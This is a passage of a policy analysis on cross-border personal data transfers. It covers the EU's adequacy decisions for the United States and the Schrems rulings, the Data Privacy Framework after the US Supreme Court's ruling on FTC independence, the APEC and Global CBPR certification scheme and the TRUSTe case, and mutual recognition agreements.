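The United States had no general privacy law for the Commission to assess, so in 2000 the Commission recognised a programme called Safe Harbour. The US Department of Commerce issued privacy principles, and companies self-certified that they followed them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that broke its promise. The Commission called its recognition an adequacy decision, but in substance it relied on the promises of individual companies.

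In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The authority considered itself bound by the Commission's decision, and the Irish High Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it was.

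The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Schrems (Judgment)* (2015), usually known as Schrems I, explains how an adequacy decision can be challenged. The decision binds national authorities, but they must still examine complaints about it with due diligence. If an authority finds a complaint convincing, it has to be able to go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. Only the Court of Justice can declare it invalid. Both annulments happened this way, so one person's complaint can end an arrangement used by thousands of companies.

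The Court then had to define "adequate", since the 1995 directive had not. It held that a foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country may use different means, provided they prove effective in practice. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could escape EU law by processing the data abroad. The Commission has little discretion in applying this test, and judges review its findings strictly, because the fundamental rights of many people are at stake.

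Safe Harbour failed the test because of what it left out:

- **Public authorities.** The principles bound the companies that signed up to them, but US authorities did not have to comply.
- **Limits on access.** Where US law conflicted with the principles, companies had to follow US law. National security therefore took precedence without any limit, and the Commission had made no finding that American rules restricted the agencies.
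- **Redress.** The FTC and private arbitrators could deal with a company's breach of its promises, but not with surveillance by the state.

The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also said that a law giving people no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing their data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

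The formal ground for annulment was narrower. The Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its law or international commitments, and Lynskey and colleagues therefore describe the annulment as technical. But the Court reached its conclusion "without there being any need to examine the content of the safe harbour principles". It annulled the decision without asking whether the rules for companies were any good, or whether Facebook had broken them. (It did say in passing that self-certification can only be reliable if someone effectively detects and punishes violations, a remark that has become important again in 2026.)

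While monitoring Safe Harbour, the Commission had itself found in 2013 that US authorities could use transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary for national security, and that Europeans had no redress. It responded by renegotiating the arrangement, but transfers continued under it until the Court annulled it in 2015.

### Privacy Shield and the second ruling

The replacement, Privacy Shield, kept the system of certified companies and added an Ombudsperson in the US government to whom Europeans could complain about surveillance. Schrems reformulated his complaint, and the case returned to the Court of Justice, which declared Privacy Shield invalid on 16 July 2020 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, press release, 2020). The annulment took effect without a transition period.

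Lynskey and colleagues identify two shortcomings behind this ruling, known as Schrems II. First, American law authorised surveillance for foreign intelligence without indicating any limits on that power. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a law that interferes with privacy to define how far the interference may go, so that a court can check whether it is proportionate. Second, Europeans could not challenge some of this surveillance in American courts, and the Ombudsperson was no substitute, because the office was not independent enough and might not have been able to bind the intelligence agencies.

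American critics saw a double standard. Kenneth Propp and Peter Swire, cited by Lynskey and colleagues, argued that the Court had held the United States to an idealised standard while the EU does not supervise its own member states' national security practices. The criticism has some force, since a German company may send data to another EU country without anyone assessing that country's intelligence service. But the Court has also applied strict standards within Europe where EU law applies. It annulled the EU's own directive on retaining telecommunications data, and national courts strongly resisted its later rulings on when governments may order such retention.

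### Contracts as the fallback

Companies that can no longer rely on an adequacy decision usually turn to standard contractual clauses, which are regulator-approved contract terms that bind a foreign recipient of personal data. The Commission publishes the text, and the exporter and the recipient sign it. Lynskey and colleagues note that these clauses are the most widely used transfer tool, although companies prefer an adequacy decision because it is less work.

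After Safe Harbour was struck down, many companies switched to the standard contractual clauses. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the clauses did not bind American intelligence agencies. The Irish data protection authority therefore suspected that the clauses were invalid too, since any American surveillance that made data unsafe under Safe Harbour would also make it unsafe under a contract.

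In Schrems II (*Facebook Ireland and Schrems*), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the standard clauses but made them much more demanding to use. The Commission examines a country's law before it adopts an adequacy decision, but it examines no country's law before approving the standard clauses, because they are the same for every country. Someone still has to examine the foreign law, because the GDPR requires that people's protection not be undermined, whichever tool a company uses. The Court gave this task above all to the exporter, working with the recipient where appropriate.

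1. Before any transfer, the exporter and the recipient must check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to keep its promises. Powers that do not go beyond what a democratic society needs for purposes such as national security are acceptable.
2. If the clauses alone are not enough, the exporter must add safeguards, for instance by encrypting the data and keeping the key in Europe.
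3. If no safeguard is sufficient, the exporter must suspend or end the transfer.
4. A recipient that can no longer comply has to tell the exporter. Where the country's law is the reason, the recipient must return or destroy the data it already has.
5. If the exporter does not act, the data protection authority must stop the transfer.

The first step is a transfer impact assessment. In principle, a dental practice in Hamburg that wants to use a booking service in a country without an adequacy decision must find out whether that country's intelligence agencies could lawfully read its patients' names. The Commission, which has specialists for such work, has got the answer wrong twice. Different exporters may also reach different conclusions about the same country, as may different national authorities. The EDPB can settle disagreements between authorities, but only if someone refers the matter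 to it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, relied on the clauses, which could do little about American surveillance law. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers to the United States within five months. Meta announced an appeal. Before the deadline passed, the Commission adopted its third adequacy decision on the United States, and Meta said it would rely on that decision for future transfers.

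The Commission and the EDPB also disagree about when a company needs a transfer tool at all. Suppose a French hotel chain sends guests' details to an American booking company that also sells directly to Europeans, and the GDPR already applies to the booking company's use of those details. Lynskey and colleagues read the Commission as saying that the hotel chain then needs no transfer tool. The EDPB says it does, and the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, has repeated the EDPB's definition of a transfer. If the EDPB is right, the hotel chain needs a transfer tool, but the Commission did not write its standard clauses for recipients already covered by the GDPR. The EDPB has a practical reason for its view, because a law that applies abroad is of limited use to a regulator that cannot enforce it there.

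### The Data Privacy Framework

The third decision, adopted on 10 July 2023, covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Its main changes address the two shortcomings identified in Schrems II. In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and provided for a new body, the Data Protection Review Court, to hear Europeans' complaints. Despite its name, it is part of the US Department of Justice.

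Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, challenged the decision in his own name. The General Court dismissed his action on 3 September 2025. His appeal, case C-703/25 P, was still pending in November 2026. The official notice, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists what he is contesting. The General Court had held that:

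- the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges do not undermine its independence
- the legal form of the text that created the Review Court does not matter, so long as the text contains sufficient safeguards
- intelligence agencies do not need prior authorisation to collect data in bulk, because judicial review afterwards is enough
- the president's power to update the list of permitted purposes in secret does not breach European human rights standards

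Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, finds this reasoning less demanding than the Schrems judgments. The General Court relied mainly on a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more latitude on national security, and set aside stricter rulings by the Court of Justice. Allioui also treats the phrase "substantially equivalent" in the French text as significant. This argument is weak because the French versions of the Schrems judgments use the same phrase, as a reader pointed out beneath the article.

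Allioui's point about timing is more important. The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, whereas the Court of Justice had held in Schrems I that later events must count. The difference may be procedural, since Latombe sued directly for annulment and Schrems's complaints came through a national court. By the time of the judgment, President Trump had ended the terms of several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a part in appointing the Review Court's judges, and the board could no longer function.

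The appeal may end without any ruling on American law. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's webinar *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), the law professor Theodore Christakis argued that Latombe has no standing, because the decision affects him no differently from millions of other people, and that the Court of Justice would therefore have no authority to comment on the framework's validity. Joe Jones of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected the judges to address the merits because so much depends on the outcome. A dismissal for lack of standing would leave the framework in force but would not protect it against a complaint brought through a national authority, as both of Schrems's were.

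### The independence of the FTC

On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal without cause of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the Data Privacy Framework, as it did under Safe Harbour.

The same day, noyb, the campaign group founded by Schrems, published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. It argues that EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country without one cannot offer essentially equivalent protection. By noyb's count, the 2023 decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The group makes the same argument about the Review Court, whose independence rests on an executive order that a president can change at any time. It wants the Commission to withdraw the 2023 decision in an orderly way.

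In July the EDPB also asked the Commission to review the framework. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the decision expressly refers to the FTC's independence and to a rule that the president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The EDPB is not running a political campaign against the framework, so its request is harder to dismiss than noyb's.

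Officials on both sides are unmoved, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said in November that the FTC still had the power and duty to enforce companies' commitments. He added that few complaints would reach it. A company must first answer the complaint, after which an independent dispute body and binding arbitration are available. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said an assessment was under way. She stressed that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that it leaves the other transfer tools intact.

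Greenstein responds to an objection about the FTC's independence by pointing to its powers. But an agency may keep all its powers and still hesitate to use them against a company that the president favours. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider independence as well as enforcement powers, so the FTC's powers alone do not answer the objection. The other complaint channels help a customer whose data a company has misused, but are less useful when a company has ignored its promises and nobody has complained.

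Klingvall's distinction between the two sides has some merit, because neither earlier framework was struck down over the FTC's oversight of companies. The Supreme Court's ruling is therefore a new kind of threat to the framework, although the Court of Justice has already said that self-certification depends on effective supervision. The ruling may also affect the surveillance side. In the 2025 webinar, Propp warned that the Review Court's independence could become untenable if the Supreme Court adopted a strong version of the theory that the president controls the whole executive. Given the Court of Justice's record, doubts about redress against surveillance are probably the greater danger.

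But an adequacy decision remains binding until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. Neither has happened, so noyb goes too far when it concludes that the framework "has just collapsed". Companies evidently still find it worth joining, since more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, compared with the roughly 2,800 US companies that Allioui reported in October 2025. Schrems told the IAPP in August that his lawyers were drafting a new complaint, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

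### Is adequacy applied evenly?

Lynskey and colleagues accuse the Commission of applying a lower standard than the Court's and of sidelining the data protection authorities. They base this on a comparison of fifteen adequacy decisions with the opinions that the authorities' joint body (the EDPB or its predecessor) gave on them.

Canada is their best example. In 2001 the authorities urged Canada to give special protection to sensitive data, such as health data, and said Canadian companies should not send Europeans' data on to other countries without contractual or similar safeguards. In its 2024 review the Commission could point only to regulators' interpretations of what counts as sensitive, and Canadian law still did not restrict onward transfers beyond requiring transparency. New Zealand had a similar gap on sensitive data, and Israel had not yet put some of its reforms into statute. The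 Commission still found all eleven countries and territories in the review adequate, under a stricter test than the one it applied when it first recognised them.

It also did so without formally consulting the EDPB. The Commission apparently reads the GDPR as requiring an opinion only when a country might lose its status. Lynskey and colleagues think the text supports consultation in every review. The EDPB's chair complained afterwards that the published evaluations did not apply the criteria consistently, and asked for more detail in future. The Korean review suggests some improvement, since the EDPB adopted a formal statement on it and agreed that Korean protection remains essentially equivalent.

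The Commission can defend its leniency by citing the Court, which said that a country can provide essentially equivalent protection by different means. Lynskey and colleagues also accept that all eleven countries and territories had reformed their laws. This defence is reasonable for sensitive data, where a regulator's guidance may have much the same effect as a statute, but it is weak for onward transfers from Canada. The Court introduced the equivalence test to stop companies from escaping EU law by moving data abroad, and telling people that their data will leave Canada does little to protect it afterwards.

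Since 2021, British law has moved away from EU law on more than automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the company behind a smart doorbell can justify some uses of its recordings as necessary for public security without weighing them against the interests of the people filmed. Another amendment doubled the duration of certain warrants for bulk personal datasets to twelve months, and intelligence chiefs can authorise access to some datasets themselves. Lynskey and colleagues argue that such weak oversight is incompatible with the Court's case law, yet the United Kingdom has kept its adequacy status. Both adequacy decisions that the Court annulled concerned the United States, where litigants had Snowden's disclosures and a famous company to complain about, so the different outcomes may partly reflect which countries attract lawsuits.

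Political influence on adequacy decisions is easier to prove, because the Commission has admitted that political and economic factors affect its approach to data flows. Future of Privacy Forum's essay *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* reports this admission and also calls the approval process lengthy and opaque. Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement in principle on the Data Privacy Framework in March 2022, eleven months before the EDPB gave its opinion. Brazil's decision was part of a broader trade partnership.

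The Commission may let political priorities decide which country it negotiates with first, since Article 45 sets no order, but it may not let them lower the standard for adequacy. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this has happened, because the decisive talks take place before the EDPB sees a draft. By then, two governments have already announced a success, and a negative opinion would embarrass them.

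### Effects on trade and foreign law

Officials regularly credit adequacy with increasing trade. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said that the agreement with Brazil "boosts digital trade", but did not put a figure on the increase. The growing membership of the Data Privacy Framework is evidence that companies value adequacy, but it does not show how much trade they would have lost without it. Many companies kept sending data under standard clauses after Schrems I, which suggests that adequacy spares companies legal work and uncertainty on transfers that many would make anyway. The benefit is probably greatest for small firms, which cannot easily pay for an assessment of a foreign country's surveillance law.

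Adequacy has had a more visible effect on foreign law, especially while a government is still seeking a decision. When Israel applied, the EU's data protection authorities sent it a list of points that required reform, and the Israeli authorities replied with an extensive report. The United States created the Review Court in response to Schrems II, but by executive order because, according to noyb, it was unable to pass the necessary legislation. The order secured a new adequacy decision within a year, but it also meant that a later president could undo the safeguard without asking Congress.

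The effect is less certain once a country has its decision. South Korea has since given people a general right to withdraw consent and a right to refuse certain automated decisions or have them explained, and it has strengthened its regulator. The EDPB welcomed these changes but did not claim that adequacy had caused them. Canada, by contrast, has not closed a gap that the Commission has known about since 2001, yet the Commission renewed its adequacy status. This makes the threat of withdrawal not very credible.

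The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many countries find essential equivalence difficult to achieve. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have adequacy decisions, but they have also joined the group behind the more flexible Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules.

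## What did the APEC and Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules achieve?

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) created a certificate that companies in several countries can obtain on much the same terms, but few companies have done so and few governments give it legal effect. IBM obtained the first one in 2013. By early 2026, about 130 companies held certificates, compared with more than 3,700 participants in the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

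### From membership to complaints

APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) is a forum of economies around the Pacific. Its ministers endorsed nine privacy principles in 2005, and its leaders endorsed a certification scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), in 2011. A separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, now runs its own version. Its *Global CBPR Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the procedure.

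Suppose a delivery company in Singapore wants to use the CBPR scheme to show foreign online shops that they can trust it with their customers' addresses. Singapore must first join the Global CBPR Forum. Under the criteria on the Forum's *Members & Associates* page, a government must show that its legal system is in line with the scheme's principles, and at least one of its privacy enforcement authorities must take part in a cooperation arrangement with foreign counterparts. Unlike Article 45 of the GDPR, the criteria do not mention independence. The US Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC therefore threatens American membership of CBPR much less than it threatens the Data Privacy Framework.

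Singapore then nominates an accountability agent, a body approved to certify companies (unrelated to AI agents). A committee of member governments examines the application, and the members decide by consensus. The first approval lasts one year, and later approvals last two. An accountability agent may certify only companies located in a member economy where it is approved to operate. Singapore's accountability agent is IMDA, which also wrote the guide to agentic AI.

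The delivery company fills in a questionnaire about how it handles personal data. IMDA checks the answers and supporting documents against the scheme's 50 current programme requirements and can ask for more evidence. If the company passes, it must publicly promise to comply. The forum's online directory then lists the company, what the certificate covers and when it expires.

After certification, the company must confirm every year that it still complies, and it must be recertified to stay in the system. If it breaks the requirements, the accountability agent can suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach, impose a financial penalty or refer the matter to the enforcement authority.

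A shopper whose address has leaked complains first to the delivery company, then to the accountability agent, and finally to the authority. The statistics that TRUSTe (2024), an American accountability agent, submitted with its renewal application total 75 complaints. In the largest group, 25 complaints, people had been unable to contact the company.

The authority enforces its own country's law. If the evidence is in another member economy, the scheme lets it ask the authority there for help, but that authority may decline.

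Processors, companies that handle personal data on another company's behalf, can get a separate certificate called Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP). For example, a payroll firm is a processor, while the employer that decides what to do with the data is the controller. The certificate indicates that the payroll firm can carry out the employer's privacy obligations, but those obligations stay with the employer, which is responsible for what the firm does and must supervise it. In some member economies, the authority cannot act directly against a certified processor, so enforcement depends on the accountability agent's contract or on action against the controller.

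### What a certificate does in law

Under the forum's rules, a CBPR-certified company must still comply with all of its domestic obligations, including privacy law. The accountability agent verifies only the scheme's own requirements. If the delivery company breaks Singaporean law, the certificate is no defence. Where the scheme's requirements are stricter than local law, the company must meet them to stay certified.

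What the certificate can do is satisfy a rule on sending data abroad, if the country that the data leaves has decided to accept it. Yang, in *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, explains how Japan and Singapore do this:

- **Japan.** A company may send personal data to a foreign recipient whose data protection system meets standards set by the privacy regulator. The regulator's guidelines accept CBPR certification as meeting them.
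- **Singapore.** The exporter must ensure that the recipient is under legal obligations at least equivalent to Singapore's. A recipient with a CBPR certificate satisfies this condition.

Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial zone with its own membership, also accept CBPR for transfers, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). Singapore accepts the processor certificate as well.

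In Japan and Singapore, the recipient needs the certificate. Japan's rule therefore helps a certified American company receive data from a Japanese shop, but doesn't help a Japanese company receive data from the United States. *More than Adequate* (Propp, 2023) notes that American law contains no general restriction on sending personal data abroad, so the Japanese company hardly needs such help. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada calls CBPR a valid mechanism for transfers, but a company gains little from this where it could already transfer data without one.

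A CBPR certificate is not a transfer tool under the GDPR, so it cannot replace an adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses. BBB National Programs, an American accountability agent, calculates in *Global CBPR Forum* that the scheme covers nearly 78% of the key requirements of the Data Privacy Framework. But CBPR applies only to companies, so even complete overlap would not address the Court of Justice's objections to government surveillance.

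### Beyond APEC

In April 2022 the governments taking part in APEC's scheme founded the Global CBPR Forum so that economies outside APEC could join. The global certificates became available in June 2025. As of March 2026 the forum had ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"), the United States and the DIFC. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom were associates. Associates must support the forum's principles and have a privacy law with a public body to enforce it. They do not have to accept certificates, although Bermuda does.

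Nine of the forum's ten members were already in the APEC scheme. The only new one is a financial zone in Dubai, so most of the forum's participants from beyond the Pacific are still associates. Other governments have shown some interest, and 28 non-member jurisdictions sent participants to its workshops in the year to April 2026.

The Global CBPR Forum has also tightened its requirements. From 1 April 2027, their number will rise from 50 to 57 and three existing ones will change, according to its *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System*. Companies will need procedures for assessing risks and for telling people about data breaches. They will also have to take more care with sensitive data and children's data, keep records of how they process data, and let people refuse direct marketing. A company that recertifies in March 2027 can follow the old requirements until its next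 recertification.

The APEC and global requirements will be identical until April 2027, so a company can prepare once and take part in both systems. After that they will differ unless APEC adopts the global system's changes. Companies in both systems could then need two assessments, although the scheme was meant to spare them this duplication.

### Who has joined

Yang counted 75 CBPR and 52 processor certificates at the end of July 2024, by the year in which companies obtained them:

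| Year | CBPR | Processor (PRP) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 | 5 | 0 |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 0 |
| 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| 2019 | 3 | 6 |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | 10 | 14 |
| 2022 | 9 | 10 |
| 2023 | 19 | 6 |
| 2024 (to July) | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **75** | **52** |

The yearly figures add up to the number of companies certified in July 2024, so they probably leave out companies that joined and later dropped out. Some companies may hold both certificates.

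American accountability agents had issued 51 of the 75 CBPR certificates and all but three of the certificates for processors. South Korea had 13 companies with CBPR certificates, Singapore six, Japan four and Taiwan one. The other four members at the time had no accountability agent of their own.

About 100 companies were certified when the global system opened in June 2025, and participation grew by 30% in the first nine months, to roughly 130. The forum says the certificates at launch covered over 2,000 entities, because one certificate can include a company's subsidiaries. But the Data Privacy Framework has more than 25 times as many participating organisations, even though only American companies can join.

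### Why so few?

The limited legal benefit of a CBPR certificate probably explains most of the gap. The FTC enforces American companies' promises under both programmes, but the Data Privacy Framework covers data from the whole EU, while a CBPR certificate helps only with data from Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and the DIFC. Even there, a company that can satisfy the transfer rules in another way doesn't need the certificate.

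The comparison is imperfect because companies certify themselves under the Data Privacy Framework but need an outside assessment for CBPR. The assessment takes money and staff time, which must deter some small firms, but this is a weaker explanation for the absence of large ones. Apple, Cisco and Mastercard are certified under CBPR, but hundreds of other multinationals could easily afford an assessment and have not sought one.

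A shortage of accountability agents holds some companies back. In 2024, a hotel group in Mexico had no Mexican accountability agent to certify it. Yang also found that 20 of the 24 companies certified outside the United States had obtained their certificates since the start of 2021, and that they made up 45% of new CBPR certificates in that period. Uptake can evidently grow where a local body offers certification. But the United States had four accountability agents in 2024 and still only 51 companies with CBPR certificates, so appointing more agents would not be enough.

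Demand for certificates also depends on how many companies have joined. When the global certificates were launched, Loretta Yuen of the Singaporean bank OCBC said the scheme would reach its full potential only with a large network of certified companies (Global CBPR Forum (2025)). A bank gains little from preferring certified suppliers if hardly any exist, and suppliers have little reason to pay for a certificate that no bank asks for. Governments could give companies another reason to get certified by accepting certificates for transfers, but only three of the ten members have been reported to do so.

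### The TRUSTe case

An accountability agent that charges for certification depends on fees from the companies it assesses, and a client can go to a competitor if the agent is strict. The best-known failure by such an agent, however, was in the routine work after certification.

TRUSTe, now part of TrustArc, sold privacy seals for companies to display on their websites and apps. It offered different seals for areas including websites, cloud services, children's privacy and participation in Safe Harbour. TRUSTe promised to review every seal holder annually, but the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become for-profit in 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit.

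TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. It also had to report in more detail on its children's seal and stop misrepresenting its certification process. All five FTC commissioners approved the final order in March 2015 (FTC (2015)). A coalition of consumer and child health groups had asked for stronger sanctions.

The company admitted no wrongdoing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), its chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the missed reviews involved clients on multiyear contracts, the "vast majority" of whom TRUSTe had reviewed every other year. That makes the lapse less serious, but a client who has already paid for several years has no reason to ask for an annual check, and the client's customers, who would benefit from one, cannot see whether it took place.

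The case concerned TRUSTe's privacy seals in general. The FTC did not name a CBPR seal in its complaint, and TRUSTe missed the reviews before it was approved as an accountability agent. Yang nevertheless counts the case among four CBPR-related actions that the FTC had taken by 2023. The case is evidence about a firm and a business model that CBPR later relied on.

APEC's oversight panel recommended TRUSTe as the scheme's first accountability agent on 19 February 2013, weeks after the end of the period covered by the FTC's allegations. Waters (2013), in *Application from TRUSTe for recognition as a CBPR Accountability Agent (AA)*, called the application "manifestly inadequate" and said the panel's assessment was not thorough enough. APEC obtained some changes and approved the application anyway. Privacy groups objected that the panel had accepted many of TRUSTe's assurances without verifying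 them (Australian Privacy Foundation (2013)).

### Complaints about the scheme itself

In December 2014 six privacy and consumer organisations asked APEC to reform or close CBPR. Their letter, the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Urgent call for reform or closure* (2014), is a hostile source, but it checks TRUSTe's programme against APEC's criteria point by point.

It found that TRUSTe's standard was lower than APEC's. APEC required security measures in proportion to the sensitivity of the data and the likely harm, whereas TRUSTe's test referred to the size of the business. TRUSTe also did not require companies to collect data fairly. Some clients further narrowed what the certificate covered in their privacy policies. Yodlee, a financial data company, excluded anything behind the login on some of its websites, which is where a customer's financial details would normally be.

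The forum has responded to such exclusions partly by allowing them. Its 2024 rules apply the requirements only to data "within the scope" of a company's certification and encourage, but do not require, the company to treat its other data the same way. The directory must state the scope, so customers can look it up, though few people ordering a parcel will.

Even the full requirements are modest. Notifying people about data breaches becomes compulsory under CBPR in April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR introduced such a duty for serious breaches. The forum describes its requirements as a minimum. A low minimum helps countries with different laws agree, but it also makes it harder for a country with a strict law to accept the certificate in place of its own safeguards.

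The letter's most damaging point was that TRUSTe had the same major owners as two companies it had certified, Yodlee and Lynda.com, and shared a director with Lynda.com. APEC's *Accountability Agent Application for CBPR* (2019) requires accountability agents to be free of actual or potential conflicts of interest. If fees count as a potential conflict, no accountability agent that charges its clients can meet this requirement literally, so in practice it has to concern ownership, directorships and other business with the client. The forum's committee can advise an accountability agent to withdraw from a particular assignment.

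In much of Asia the accountability agents are public or semi-public bodies, such as IMDA and the Korea Internet Security Agency. They depend less on pleasing clients, though a government may still want its own companies to get a certificate that helps them abroad. The forum's rules address part of this problem by excluding a government from the committee's work on any accountability agent it wholly or partly owns.

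The forum's rules include a severe sanction for bad accountability agents. If the committee recommends ending an agent's recognition, the agent loses it unless all members agree that it may stay. The certificates it has issued in the economy concerned then end too. In July 2024 TrustArc accounted for 38 of the 75 CBPR certificates and 31 of the 52 for processors. Removing it would have ended more than half of the scheme's certificates, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong, so members would probably hesitate to use the sanction.

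Enforcement against companies has also been limited. The six organisations reported in 2014 that false claims of certification outnumbered genuine ones, and that nobody appeared to be looking for them. The FTC brought four CBPR-related actions in the scheme's first decade, and one of them, the TRUSTe case, was not mainly about CBPR. The forum has since required a public directory with expiry dates, which the organisations had asked for. A shop can now check whether its delivery company's certificate is valid, but someone still has to act when it isn't.

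### The case for certification

Yang defends the use of private or semi-public assessors. Privacy laws require "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, but lawmakers can't specify in advance what is appropriate for every company, and regulators know less about a company's systems than the company does. Yang argues that specialist assessors can close some of that gap. Companies already buy private information security certificates, such as ISO 27001, though no law requires them to. CBPR adds public control, because the member governments must approve each accountability agent, and the agent must assess companies against agreed requirements.

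Baker (2026), in *Global CBPRs*, a post on the forum's blog, argues that no regulator can examine every company that sends data abroad, so accountability agents should do the standard checks and leave regulators free to pursue serious offenders. (Baker also proposes extending the scheme to AI through additional modules.) Relying on accountability agents works only if somebody checks them. The six organisations say that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews and that the FTC acted after a six-year campaign by privacy advocates.

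Baker adds that small firms suffer most from having to comply with dozens of transfer regimes, and that a certificate accepted in many countries would help them. This is plausible, particularly for a small processor unknown outside its own country. But the certificate is not yet accepted widely enough to replace many of those regimes, and the certified companies that Yang names are mostly multinationals.

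Yang also argues that CBPR might lead laws to converge. Countries join because it requires little of them. Their companies then adopt similar practices, which gives governments less reason to restrict transfers, and some governments accept the certificate in their own law, as Japan and Singapore did. If every member did this, one certificate would be enough for transfers throughout the group, even if members' privacy laws still differed. Yang therefore thinks the scheme's weak legal force may be temporary, and advises against making acceptance compulsory for now because this would deter new members.

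The first steps have happened, but more than a decade after IBM's certificate, most members have not made CBPR a basis for transfers. Voluntary acceptance may have been necessary to get ten members into one scheme, but it gives companies little reason to join. Yang is probably right that a compulsory rule would deter some governments. The forum could make a smaller demand and require all new members to accept certificates for transfers, as it already requires of those that do not intend to use an accountability agent. This would slow recruitment, but each new member would make the certificate more useful.

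## When have mutual recognition agreements worked?

Each government can decide whether to accept a CBPR certificate, but under a mutual recognition agreement it promises to accept the other side's conformity assessments or, more rarely, the other side's rules. These agreements have worked best for products such as radio equipment and lifeboat lights, where both sides already relied on international standards. The best-documented agreement, between the EU and the United States, failed in two sectors where regulators checked safety differently, and took 19 years to start in another.

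It is easier to find out whether an agreement is in operation than whether it does much good. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 agreements worldwide but found hardly any reports on how they are used.

### Recognising tests or recognising rules

The German authority in the pram example might accept the Singaporean laboratory's report on the spending limit because it trusts the laboratory to test against EU requirements, or because it considers Singapore's own requirements good enough. Agreements on products also differ in whether they recognise the other side's testing or its requirements.

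Governments can recognise each other's tests by letting a laboratory in the exporting country check products against the importing country's requirements. The importing country keeps all its rules and only has to trust the laboratory. The House of Commons Library (2018) calls this "a much more limited concept" than recognition of rules, in which the importing country admits products that meet the exporting country's requirements because it regards them as equivalent to its own.

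The difference in cost can be large. Imagine a Danish firm that makes the small lights that help rescuers find a lifeboat at night. It already sells them in the EU and wants to enter the American market, where (in this example) the rules require a different design. With invented figures, its extra costs might be:

| Extra cost of entering the US market | No agreement | Recognition of tests | Recognition of rules |
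|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Redesigning the light | €60,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| Testing it against US rules | €25,000 | €15,000 | €0 |
| **Total** | **€85,000** | **€75,000** | **€0** |

Recognition of tests lets the firm use a Danish laboratory, which is cheaper and probably quicker than an American one, but the firm still has to make and test a second light. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between the rules, which recognition of tests does not remove.

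An EU–US agreement on marine equipment, in force since 1 July 2004, would in fact help the Danish firm. According to Transportstyrelsen's *EU/USA Mutual recognition agreement on marine equipment*, certain equipment with type approval on one side may be sold on the other. The agreement began with some 49 types of equipment, and the product list in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023) includes lifeboat lights. It was relatively easy to conclude because both sides had already aligned their requirements with those of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. Equipment that contains a radio transmitter still needs separate certification from the US communications regulator.

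Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements in which countries recognise one another's rules without first aligning them: the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In both, the partners had unusually integrated economies and some common institutions. Even the EU harmonises many product rules, and its court can make member states recognise one another's rules in the remaining cases.

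### Privacy and the EU–Japan findings

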